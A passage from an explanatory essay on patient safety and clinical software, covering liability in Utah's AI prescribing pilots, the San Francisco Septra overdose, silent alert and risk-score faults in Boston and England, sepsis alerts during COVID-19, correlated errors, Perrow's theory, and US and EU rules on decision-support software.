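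The clinic presumably remains responsible for its own mistakes, such as testing someone who already has blurred vision, ignoring a failed scan or forgetting to send a referral. Many of the weak points in eye screening are of this kind, so the manufacturer's promise may cover only a minority of the patients who come to harm.

Missed cases also seldom lead to a claim. A patient who loses sight three years after a negative result may blame diabetes, and to win a claim would have to show that the disease was already visible in the old photographs. If the clinic has kept the photographs, another expert can reread them, which is impossible when a doctor only looked into the eye and wrote "normal" in the notes.

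Under Utah's agreements, by contrast, every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician who is responsible for it, and each company must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside its own money for claims. Patients keep all their usual rights to sue. The agreements waive only state rules, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

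An injured patient therefore has someone to hold responsible, but that person may have had no chance to prevent the injury. In the third stage of the acne pilot, up to 90% of prescriptions could carry the name of a physician who never saw the case. The physician can still insist on strict limits before the software starts, and the risk of being held personally responsible is a strong reason to do so.

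## Can one error reach many patients?

Most of the errors so far have involved one tool and one patient, with people in between who could stop them. Software can tighten this coupling in two ways. First, one system's output can become an order that the next system carries out, so a mistake travels further through one patient's care before anyone questions it. Second, many patients can depend on the same model, data feed or update, so one fault can give all of them the same wrong result. Reviewers who look at one patient at a time can easily miss this kind of correlated error.

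### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease that affects the bowels was admitted to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, for a routine colonoscopy. His medicines that evening should have included one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he took 38½ times that dose, one pill at a time.

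The Hospitalist traces the mistake to one wrong number in a field of the ordering software. The software warned that the dose was too high, but colleagues had told the doctor to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). A pharmacist then approved the order despite another warning. Skeptical Scalpel's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists a later investigation's findings, including an overly complex ordering program and a satellite pharmacy that was too busy and open to distraction.

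The order went next to a $7 million pill-packing robot, which sealed the tablets in barcoded packages and bound them onto half a dozen plastic rings. Rough Type, the blog of the technology writer Nicholas Carr, quotes a hospital pharmacist as saying that technicians then only sorted the packages by destination, because the hospital had dropped the pharmacist check on the robot's work. The robot was so accurate that the check seemed unnecessary.

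The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor that night. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose was large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scanner confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills. He felt anxious, confused and numb. Hours after the dose he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

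| Check | What it compared | Why the error passed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at order entry | The order with a normal dose | The doctor dismissed it |
| Pharmacist's approval | The order with a normal dose | A busy pharmacist approved it despite a warning |
| Inspection of the robot's packages | Nothing | The hospital had dropped this check |
| Barcode scan | The package with the order | They matched |
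| Nurse's judgement | The dose with her experience | She trusted the scan |

A barcode scan checks the package against the order, so it can catch the wrong package or the wrong patient but not a wrong order. Here the package and the order matched because both had the same mistake, and the nurse took the match as evidence that the dose was right.

Counting the checks would therefore have overstated how safe the system was. If four independent checks each miss one wrong order in ten, 1 in 10,000 gets past all of them, but if two of the four can't detect a wrong order at all, 1 in 100 gets through.

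In this case, the decision support correctly warned of the overdose. Staff dismissed the warnings but trusted the order, although both came from the same computer system. The hospital had both alert fatigue and automation bias, and each made the other more dangerous.

An excerpt from Chris Clearfield and András Tilcsik's book *Meltdown*, published by Big Think, presents the overdose alongside Perrow's theory of complex, tightly coupled systems. The system was clearly complex, but less clearly tightly coupled. A routine antibiotic can usually wait an hour, and the nurse could have called the pharmacy before the boy swallowed anything. There was time to stop the error, but every step made the order look more official, which removed people's reasons to use that time.

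Returning to paper would not obviously be safer. Skeptical Scalpel thinks a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets by hand would probably have questioned the dose, but paper ordering could take up to 50 steps, and illegible handwriting also caused errors. AHRQ PSNet credits electronic ordering with markedly fewer prescribing errors, largely because it standardises doses and eliminates handwriting. Robert Wachter, the San Francisco physician who wrote a book about the case, told GBH that technology makes care better and safer on balance.

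In the formula e × m × r, electronic ordering lowers e (the chance of an error) but may raise m (the chance that review misses it). For instance, if wrong orders fell from 50 to 10 in every 10,000, but the share that reached the patient rose from 10% to 50%, five patients would get a wrong dose either way. A hospital that counted only wrong orders would then record an 80% improvement even though patients were no safer. The actual balance is probably better than in this example.

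### AI agents that write orders

The doctor in San Francisco meant to give one tablet. If the pharmacist had called to ask about 38½ tablets, the doctor would probably have recognised the mistake at once. An AI agent, software that carries out a series of steps by itself, can weaken this safeguard. If an agent reads the record and drafts a prescription, and a doctor signs it without working out the dose, no one has decided on a dose independently to compare with the draft. A pharmacist who calls the doctor may only hear the draft's dose repeated.

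Some AI assistants that listen to consultations and write the notes can now also draft orders for the doctor to sign. The Utah pilots are meant to eventually let software issue prescriptions without a doctor's advance approval.

Utah's limits would rule out an error like the one in San Francisco because the renewal software can't change a dose and the acne software can't prescribe tablets. These limits work even when no one is paying attention, so they are more dependable than requiring another signature. They do less about prescriptions that have become wrong over time, because a pharmacist who compares a renewal with last year's prescription will find a match, much as the nurse did when scanning the drug.

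An agent that placed orders in a hospital would also affect the safety of unmodified equipment. Packing robots, drug pumps and barcode scanners carry out or confirm whatever order they receive. A hospital may have judged them safe when doctors wrote all the orders, but that judgement depended on the kinds of mistakes doctors make and how often they make them. The hospital would have to reassess the equipment with the agent's mistakes in mind.

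A second program that checks the agent's orders would help only if it used different information. Suppose a nurse weighs a child at 84 pounds, or 38 kilograms, and enters the weight as 84 kilograms. An agent that doses by weight would order 2.2 times the right amount. A dose checker that reads the same record would miss the error, but a nurse who looks at the child might notice it.

Agents also spread one error to many patients more easily than doctors do. A doctor who misunderstands a prescribing rule misapplies it only to their own patients, and a colleague may notice. If an agent renews 300 prescriptions a day and a faulty update takes effect on Monday morning, the agent will have processed 1,500 renewals with the fault by Friday evening. A physician who reviews the renewals weekly may then find the fault quickly, but too late to stop any of those prescriptions from reaching the pharmacy.

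### Four broken alerts in Boston

Shared faults long predate AI agents, and some of the best evidence about them comes from simple alerts. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used alert counts from before and after each fault to estimate how many alerts staff should have seen during it, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends.

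| Alert | What broke | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed but the rule kept the old one | About 39 months | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions that no child could meet | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts |
| Reminders throughout the record | A software upgrade disrupted the code behind them | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
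| Aspirin or similar drugs for heart disease | A drug classification service failed after a server restarted | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was smaller than the number of alerts. The study didn't measure how many of them missed a test or received the wrong drug.

Amiodarone treats abnormal heart rhythms but can damage the thyroid, so the hospital wanted patients taking it to have a thyroid test every year. In November 2009, the drug's code in the record changed from 40 to 7099. Patients who were already taking it kept the old code, and their alerts still worked. Alerts for new patients, who got the new code, did not work, but they were not due until after a year of treatment, so the fault had no visible effect in the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the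 old code stopped the drug and patients with the new code started it. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when he demonstrated the alert and it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day.

After that discovery, the team graphed all 201 active alerts and immediately noticed the gap in the lead alert. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking status to a rule for two-year-olds without specifying which values to accept, so the software treated both conditions as false for every child. The alert started working again in 2011, after someone removed the conditions. Nobody had recorded either change in the official log, and an automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

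Patients had some protection from both faults. Doctors who remembered the thyroid test could order it without a reminder, and the lead alerts for one-, three- and four-year-olds still worked, so a child who missed the test at two might have had it at three. But a year is a long time for a small child to live with lead in the home. Doctors who ordered the thyroid test from memory also made the broken alert harder to notice.

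Extra alerts were much easier to notice than missing ones. After the upgrade, alerts for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. Staff complained straight away, and the hospital fixed the problem within days. Staff also reported the extra aspirin alerts almost immediately, although the technical teams took weeks to find the cause because it was in a separate service. Few people notice a missing alert, which Wright and colleagues compare to the dog in a Sherlock Holmes story whose silence is the clue.

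The researchers surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software, to see whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed at least one malfunction on an upgrade of the health record system, and the same number blamed a change in codes or data fields. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users.

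The survey went to a professional mailing list, and people with faults to report may have been more likely to answer, so 93% is not an estimate for all American hospitals. But the officers could only report faults that someone had found, which lowers the figure. David Bates, one of the researchers, called the known cases the "tip of the iceberg" in Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*.

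Later studies show that Boston was probably not unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar faults recurring across organisations and record systems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more, all involving how a drug enters the body. For example, a rule meant for drugs that circulate in the blood may also respond to a skin cream. Some of these faults produced false alerts and others suppressed real ones.

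### A heart-risk score in England

The faults in Boston affected one organisation, but a similar fault in England spread through about 2,600 general practices. Doctors there use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, which helps them decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The company TPP had built the calculator into SystmOne, its patient-record software.

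The QRISK2 calculator and TPP's SystmOne used different sets of codes for illnesses and other facts about patients. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that the calculator already lacked some codes before it became part of SystmOne, and that the translation between the two sets contained mistakes. As a result, the calculator could work from an incomplete or incorrect medical history. TPP identified the errors in April 2016, but they could affect scores going back to 2009. The company estimated that they affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or roughly 100 per practice.

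Most of the scores were only slightly wrong, some too high and others too low. Small errors matter when treatment depends on a threshold. Under the guidance in 2016, doctors offered statins to people whose risk was above 10% if lifestyle changes weren't enough. A patient whose true risk was 10.5% but was displayed as 9.5% might therefore have gone without a statin. The UK regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients low, and TPP expected only a "handful" to need another appointment.

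A low risk for each patient can add up to substantial harm without any doctor noticing. In a hypothetical example, 2% of the 265,000 patients, or 5,300 people, wrongly miss out on a statin that would have prevented a heart attack or stroke in 1 in 50 of them. The result is 106 avoidable heart attacks and strokes, or about one for every 25 practices over the whole period, so a doctor who saw one would have no reason to suspect the calculator.

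The English case had strong buffers once people knew about the fault. TPP disabled the tool at the regulator's direction, and Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that doctors who tried to use it were sent to an online version. The online version was accurate, and so was the built-in one if a doctor cleared the form and entered everything by hand. Delaying a ten-year risk estimate by a few weeks does little harm. But the fault had lasted about seven years, most of the ten-year period covered by a score from 2009.

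Some of the lost information could not be recovered. Pulse's *In full*, a letter from NHS England to general practices, discusses patients who were already taking statins because of an old score above 10%, but whose new score was lower. The statin had reduced their cholesterol, so the new score couldn't show whether they had needed the drug. NHS England suggested that practices explain this uncertainty and let patients choose whether to try stopping the statin.

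### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

A shared model can cause trouble in many places at once even if nobody has broken it. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems from the Epic sepsis model, whose accuracy was already poor. They compared the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it.

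| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

A nurse with five patients would have gone from about one alert every two days to one a day. Two weeks later, the total had risen further, to 1,504 a day.

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. That would raise the percentage of patients with alerts, but it can't explain why the number of alerts also rose. If only patients without alerts had left, the share would have reached about 14%, but the daily total would have stayed at 953. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients who were sicker, or whose COVID-19 resembled sepsis in the model's inputs. The study didn't test how many alerts were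 correct. Even correct ones may have been less useful than usual, because hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis.

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported getting too many. It could do so because doctors and nurses had never stopped looking for sepsis themselves. A hospital that had cut back its own checks and relied on the model would have found it much harder to switch the alerts off.

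The surge also shows how one cause can both create errors and weaken the buffer against them. The pandemic gave nurses more alerts to assess just as their patients became sicker and needed more of their time. A hospital that had measured m in a quiet month would have overestimated how well its staff could catch the model's errors in April 2020.

### What an average hides

The earlier model of harm gave a rate of 0.6% per patient, or 600 people in every 100,000. If errors strike patients independently, the total hardly changes from year to year. Its standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is about 24:

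√(100,000 × 0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 24

A shared fault might also have a 1% chance of occurring in any year and harm 6% of patients, or 6,000, when it does. It would add only 60 cases a year on average, but about one year in a hundred would have 6,000 extra cases and the rest would have none.

| | Independent errors only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmed per year | 600 | 660 |
| Harmed in an ordinary year | About 600 | About 600 |
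| Harmed in a year with the fault | Does not apply | About 6,600 |
| Standard deviation | 24 | About 600 |

The average rises by a tenth, while the standard deviation rises about 25-fold. A hospital that compares two tools by average rate of harm would see little difference between these columns, but it would need far more spare staff and beds to cope with the worst year in the second. If the hospital were already full, the 6,000 patients would also displace others whom the fault had not affected.

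Correlation between patients explains the difference. For N patients who each have a chance p of harm, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

ρ is the correlation between any two patients' outcomes. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the last bracket is 1. In the example with the shared fault, ρ is only about 0.005, which would be almost impossible to notice by comparing pairs of patients. But the formula multiplies it by 99,999, so the bracket is about 545.

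A good safety record is weak evidence that a hospital is safe from such a fault. If the fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, a hospital has about a 90% chance of avoiding it for ten years. Its managers could accurately report harm close to 0.6% each year for a decade and still risk a year eleven times worse.

Whether hospitals share software also matters. Suppose 100 hospitals each treat 100,000 patients a year, and any program they use has a 1% chance each year of a fault that harms 6,000 patients at every hospital using it. If the hospitals all use different programs with independent faults, there is about a 63% chance that at least one hospital is affected in a given year, and the others can learn from it and take some of its patients. If they all use the same program, there is a 99% chance that no one is harmed and a 1% chance that 600,000 people are. The long-run average is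 the same in both cases, but a fault in the shared program leaves no unaffected hospital nearby to help.

Faults in shared software are easier to repair. After TPP corrected the English calculator, it could recalculate scores for every practice and give doctors lists of the patients to review first. With 2,600 separate calculators, each practice would have had to find and fix its own mistakes, and many might never have done so. A supplier can also search millions of records for patterns that would be invisible in one practice. But someone has to find the fault first, which took about seven years in this case.

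### Whether silent harm is a normal accident

Jabin's theory of silent failure describes how faults like these develop. A risk emerges when software doesn't fit the work around it. It stays hidden because staff can't see inside the system and because they work around its problems. It spreads through shared infrastructure, and people recover from it only if someone notices, knows who should act and has a way to carry on working. The stages also reinforce one another, since a hidden fault spreads further, and staff who see no effective repair invent more workarounds, which make the fault harder to see.

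Jabin cites Perrow and calls the shared infrastructure tightly coupled. That is true of how a wrong result spreads, since the software delivers it to each new patient without a pause in which anyone could intervene. But the English calculator was loosely coupled by Perrow's criteria, because the process could wait and doctors had another method that worked. The calculator still gave wrong scores to more than a quarter of a million people. Loose coupling in each patient's care gives people a chance to limit the harm from an error, but the error can still reach many patients.

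A normal accident also requires several failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated. The lead alert doesn't meet this requirement, because the most likely explanation is that one person edited the wrong rule. In England, missing and mistranslated codes led directly to wrong scores. Both cases look more like Perrow's component failure accidents, except that they lasted for years. The thyroid alert is closer to a normal accident. The rule was correct when written and changing the drug's code was ordinary maintenance, but the alert failed because the rule relied on the old code.

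The San Francisco overdose is the best example of an accident caused by a combination of failures. It required a wrong entry, ignored warnings, a missing check on the robot and a barcode scan that gave false reassurance, and it harmed one patient. The simplest faults reached the most people, so a hospital that worries only about unusual combinations of failures could overlook the larger danger.

The label matters in practice because Perrow thought normal accidents were inevitable. Jabin agrees that some digital risks are unavoidable in complex systems, but thinks people can anticipate more of them as they learn the common patterns. The Boston survey supports this more hopeful view, since 18 of 29 information officers had seen this kind of failure after an upgrade, which makes it foreseeable. However, Jabin's theory can't show how common silent failures are, because incident reports include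 only failures that someone noticed.

### How people find silent faults

In the Boston survey, 24 of the 29 officers had learned of malfunctions from users, 9 through testing, and 6 through reports on how the software was performing. User complaints work well for detecting alerts that appear for the wrong patient but badly for detecting alerts that disappear. Complaints also have to reach someone who can act. At Brigham and Women's, users often knew about faults, but safety leaders and software developers mostly did not.

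Counting alerts can reveal some of the faults that users miss. The lead alert fired about 208 fewer times a day than expected, so a daily count would have shown the problem almost at once. The thyroid alert's fault would have been harder to catch because the alert lost about 29% of its expected firings over the whole period so gradually that each week looked much like the one before. To notice the decline, someone would have had to compare the number of alerts with the number of patients due for a test.

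Test patients are better suited to gradual faults. A hospital can create an imaginary patient who has taken amiodarone for two years without a thyroid test, and check after each software change that the alert appears. A test patient exposed the fault in 2013, though by accident. Test patients have to resemble new patients as well as old ones, because one created before November 2009 would have kept the old drug code, and the alert would still have appeared.

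A practice could have exposed the English fault by entering the same 50 patients into both the built-in calculator and the independent online version. If 5% of the built-in scores were clearly wrong, this check would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If the fault affected only 1 patient in 1,000, the chance would fall to about 5%, and choosing patients with unusual diagnoses would work better than picking them at random.

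Testing before release can't replace these checks, because many faults arise later. Bates told Health Data Management that most of the problems his team studied came from changes on the hospital's side after installation. An outside supplier might not know that a hospital had edited a rule or changed a drug code.

Monitoring can share the alert's fault. If a dashboard had counted amiodarone patients by the old code, it would have left out the same new patients as the alert did. Its patient count would have fallen along with the number of alerts, and it would have wrongly shown that everyone who needed a reminder was getting one.

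## What rules follow from a tool's place on the chart?

Perrow ended *Normal Accidents* by recommending which technologies society should give up, which it should limit, and which it should keep and make safer. American and European rules on medical software also depend partly on whether people can catch an error in time, though no law on such software follows his scheme.

### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

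Perrow drew a second chart for these recommendations. Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), the course summary of *Normal Accidents*, describes the chart's two measures. Net catastrophic potential combines the risks of system accidents and component failure accidents. The cost of alternatives is what it would take to get the same benefit another way.

| Category | Catastrophic potential and alternatives | Perrow's examples |
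|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Less extreme on one or both measures | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highways |

A system's complexity and coupling alone do not determine whether Perrow would keep or abandon it. Chemical and nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, but he wanted to keep chemical plants and abandon nuclear ones.

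A loosely coupled clinical tool belongs under "tolerate and improve". As Piccard explains, Perrow reserved the word "catastrophic" for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, or do lasting damage to the health of thousands. A sepsis score that a nurse checks at the bedside is very unlikely to do either. Clinical tools differ more in how hard they are to do without. The University of Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts in 2020 because its staff were still looking for sepsis themselves, but a clinic that gave up automated eye screening might leave many patients with no screening.

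An AI agent that wrote orders for many hospitals would be closer to "restrict", because one faulty update could affect thousands of patients before anyone reviewed a case. Hospitals also already have an alternative, which is to have a doctor decide on each order.

The scheme works less well for a tool that does little good. At Michigan, the first Epic sepsis model was no better than chance before clinicians began testing or treating the patient. Its catastrophic potential was low, so it would fall under "tolerate and improve" on Perrow's chart, but a hospital with that result might do better to switch it off.

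### Frequent harm that is never a catastrophe

Medical errors mostly harm people one at a time, and Perrow's chart gives such harm little weight. If a tool caused one avoidable death a year at each of the 731 hospitals using the second Epic sepsis model in 2025, the yearly total would be higher than the death toll of almost any plane crash, but each hospital would have only one. Piccard notes that Perrow also left out the damage from burning fossil fuels, because it is diffuse and comes from normal operation. Many false alerts and missed cases are like this too, since they come from software working as its developers built it.

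Perrow treated catastrophes differently because risk assessors count 50 deaths in scattered road accidents the same as 50 deaths in a town of 100 people, although the second destroys a community. This is a good argument for giving concentrated deaths extra weight, but it doesn't justify giving scattered deaths almost no weight.

The best reply to the objection is that Perrow did not regard tolerated systems as safe. He put highways and mining in this category, and both kill people in small numbers every year. He thought such systems corrected themselves to some extent and that modest efforts could improve them. Frequent harm also provides evidence about what works. A road authority can count the crashes at a junction before and after it changes the layout, but reactor accidents are too rare for such a comparison.

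But this works only if someone counts the harm. Police record road deaths, whereas a hospital may record a death after a missed sepsis alert only as a death from sepsis. Patients can't easily press for improvement either, because many don't know that a model has scored them. Perrow distinguished the users of a system, who usually accept some of its risk, from innocent bystanders. If a false alert for one patient fills the last intensive care bed and another patient's operation is cancelled as a result, the second patient is a bystander, and is even less likely to learn that software played a part.

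### The American exemption

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions software must meet to be excluded.

| Condition | Example of software that fails it |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors | A program that looks for strokes on brain scans |
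| It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as diagnoses, test results or guidelines | A program that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | An insulin-dose calculator for patients |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on it | An alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis |

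The fourth condition makes clinician review part of the law. The first condition has little to do with coupling, because a program that reads images counts as a device even if a specialist checks every result and the patient can wait for months.

The statute's four conditions do not mention time, but the FDA added it when interpreting them. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* reports that the guidance of September 2022 was much narrower than a 2019 draft and excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the FDA put this exclusion under the third condition, so software for urgent decisions did not count as "supporting" a professional. Software that gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction did not count either. Mondaq's *Developers Take Note FDA Issues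 Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* reports that part of the FDA's reasoning was that a single answer may cause more automation bias than a list of options. A program that gives one answer could therefore need authorisation even if the doctor had weeks to check it.

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote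 innovation".

The revision made two changes that affect coupling. The FDA now considers time only under the fourth condition, because a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also no longer intends to enforce device rules on software that fails the third condition by giving a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This leniency doesn't cover software for urgent decisions, which still fails the fourth condition.

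The FDA illustrates the line with pairs of similar programs.

| Exempt, or a device that the FDA does not intend to regulate | Device that the FDA does regulate | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Score for future heart attacks and similar events | Score for such events in the next 24 hours | Time |
| Advice on care for chronic back pain | Advice on care for back pain after an injury | Time |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during the operation, from near-real-time measurements | Time |
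| Suggested antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | The same, with an analysis of spectroscopy data | Type of data |
| Ranked cancer drugs, with the full studies behind the ranking | Ranked depression treatments, without the full studies | What the doctor can review |

The guidance isn't legally binding, and some cases remain open. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the transcript of a public briefing in March 2026, FDA officials explained that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the fourth condition. The answer depends on whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

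A tool's place on the chart can differ between hospitals that use the same software. The second Epic sepsis model, for example, typically gave much more warning time in Oregon than at Emory. The FDA classifies software by its intended use, so a developer gets one classification for both places.

### Review that happens and review that could happen

The American statutory test is whether the software is intended to enable review, not whether review happens. The FDA recommends that developers describe the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies in plain language, and that the software show which of a patient's data are missing. A developer can do all of this without showing that any clinician has ever caught an error. Asked at the March briefing what usability evidence would demonstrate adequate review, an FDA official said the agency had no specific recommendations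 but might request such evidence if it doubted that a product qualified.

The cancer and depression programs in the table both rank treatments by comparing the patient with people in clinical studies. The cancer program can be exempt because it provides the full studies and identifies the closest matches, even though a wrong cancer drug may do more harm than a wrong antidepressant. The exemption makes sense if oncologists read the studies, but an oncologist with a 20-minute appointment would need 50 minutes to read five studies at ten minutes each.

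Even a clinician who looks at the evidence may not catch the mistake. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians usually gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the language model's wrong one. The FDA says software built on a language model may qualify for the exemption if it sufficiently enables independent review. Listing sources is an obvious way for a developer to attempt this.

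The test also does little about missed cases, because a missed case produces no recommendation to review. The FDA counts failing to act because the software gave no prompt as a form of automation bias. But its examples of software that can be exempt include reminders for preventive care, like the Boston alert that stopped reminding doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. Doctors could have reviewed the basis of every alert they saw and still not noticed that others were missing.

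In the test's defence, the FDA regulates products and can't inspect the staffing of every ward. A doctor can't review a recommendation if its basis is hidden, so making review possible is a necessary first step. The test also excludes urgent decisions, where a careful review is least likely.

The FDA could measure actual review more closely by asking for a trial with planted errors. A developer would give typical users a mixture of right and wrong outputs, under the usual time pressure, and report how many of the wrong ones they caught. The results would give a rough value for m, the chance that review misses an error, and help hospitals decide how much time to set aside for review. Nystrom (2020) similarly argues in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?* that a simulation should reveal when, how and where a tool could fail. Many manufacturers instead simulate ordinary situations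 in which their tool looks effective.

### European rules on devices and oversight

European device law sorts software mainly by the harm a wrong decision could cause, and has no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually goes into a middle risk class, and into a higher one if a mistake could lead to surgery, serious deterioration, irreversible damage or death. This takes account of irreversible steps, which the American exemption does not do directly.

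The AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes most AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

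The duty of human oversight does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Medical-device rules | Since 26 May 2021, with a transition for older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 |
| AI Act, for listed high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients | From 2 December 2027 |
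| AI Act, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The device transition is long because certification bodies had limited capacity and many manufacturers were unprepared, so the European Commission feared that critical devices would disappear from the market. The AI Act was delayed partly because developers still lack the technical standards for complying with it. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

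Many older tools will still be exempt from the duty after August 2028. Except for systems intended for public authorities, the European Union applies it to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. But a tool can start to behave differently without any change to its design, as the Epic model did when COVID-19 changed the mix of patients.

The duty could also become narrower. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equal protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. The articles it may limit include Article 14, on design for oversight, but not Article 26, on the people who do the overseeing. The amendment also softened a separate duty to train staff, so organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't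 have to guarantee a particular level. The European Commission (2025) has also proposed revising the device rules, including how the AI Act refers to them.

On paper, the European approach comes closer than the American one to requiring real review. A hospital has to name competent people and give them authority, but it doesn't have to show how many errors they catch. It could appoint a well-trained doctor to oversee a sepsis model who is also responsible for forty patients at night and may have little time to review the model's output.

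### Measures that preserve the buffers

These laws leave much of the testing to hospitals. The FDA does not review exempt American software before sale, so a hospital's own tests may be the only independent ones the software gets.

**Local validation** protects a hospital against a model that works elsewhere but not on its own patients. Because the second Epic model needed such different cut-offs at different sites, Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test it locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to test, so a poorer hospital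 that buys a ready-made model is less likely to know whether it works there.

A basic test doesn't need a huge number of patients. If a model really catches 60% of sepsis cases, a sample of n cases measures this with a margin of error of about:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

With 92 cases, the margin of error is 10 percentage points either way. If 4% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs the records of about 2,300 stays to find that many cases. Those records are enough to tell a model that catches 60% of cases from one that catches 33%, as the first version did at Michigan, but far too few to show whether the model saves lives.

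**A silent trial** can expose problems that tests on old records may miss. The software runs on current patients, but nobody sees its output. In Houston, a silent trial could have shown that the Epic model's alerts came late, before doctors had to deal with the pop-ups. Silent trials also keep the alerts from influencing which patients count as sepsis cases. The four health systems in the 2026 study kept the first version running silently after they switched to the second, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. But a silent trial measures only e, the chance that the tool errs. It can't show whether nurses would catch the false alerts, because nobody reviews them.

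**Staged release** limits correlated errors. If a supplier sends an update to 5% of its customers first, a fault found quickly affects only those customers' patients. For the heart-risk calculator in England, the first stage would have been about 130 of the 2,600 practices. Staging alone would probably not have been enough, because the scores looked plausible and nobody found the fault for about seven years. The first practices would also have needed to compare some scores with the independent online calculator before the rest received the software. Utah's acne pilot instead loosens physicians' supervision in stages as the number of patients grows.

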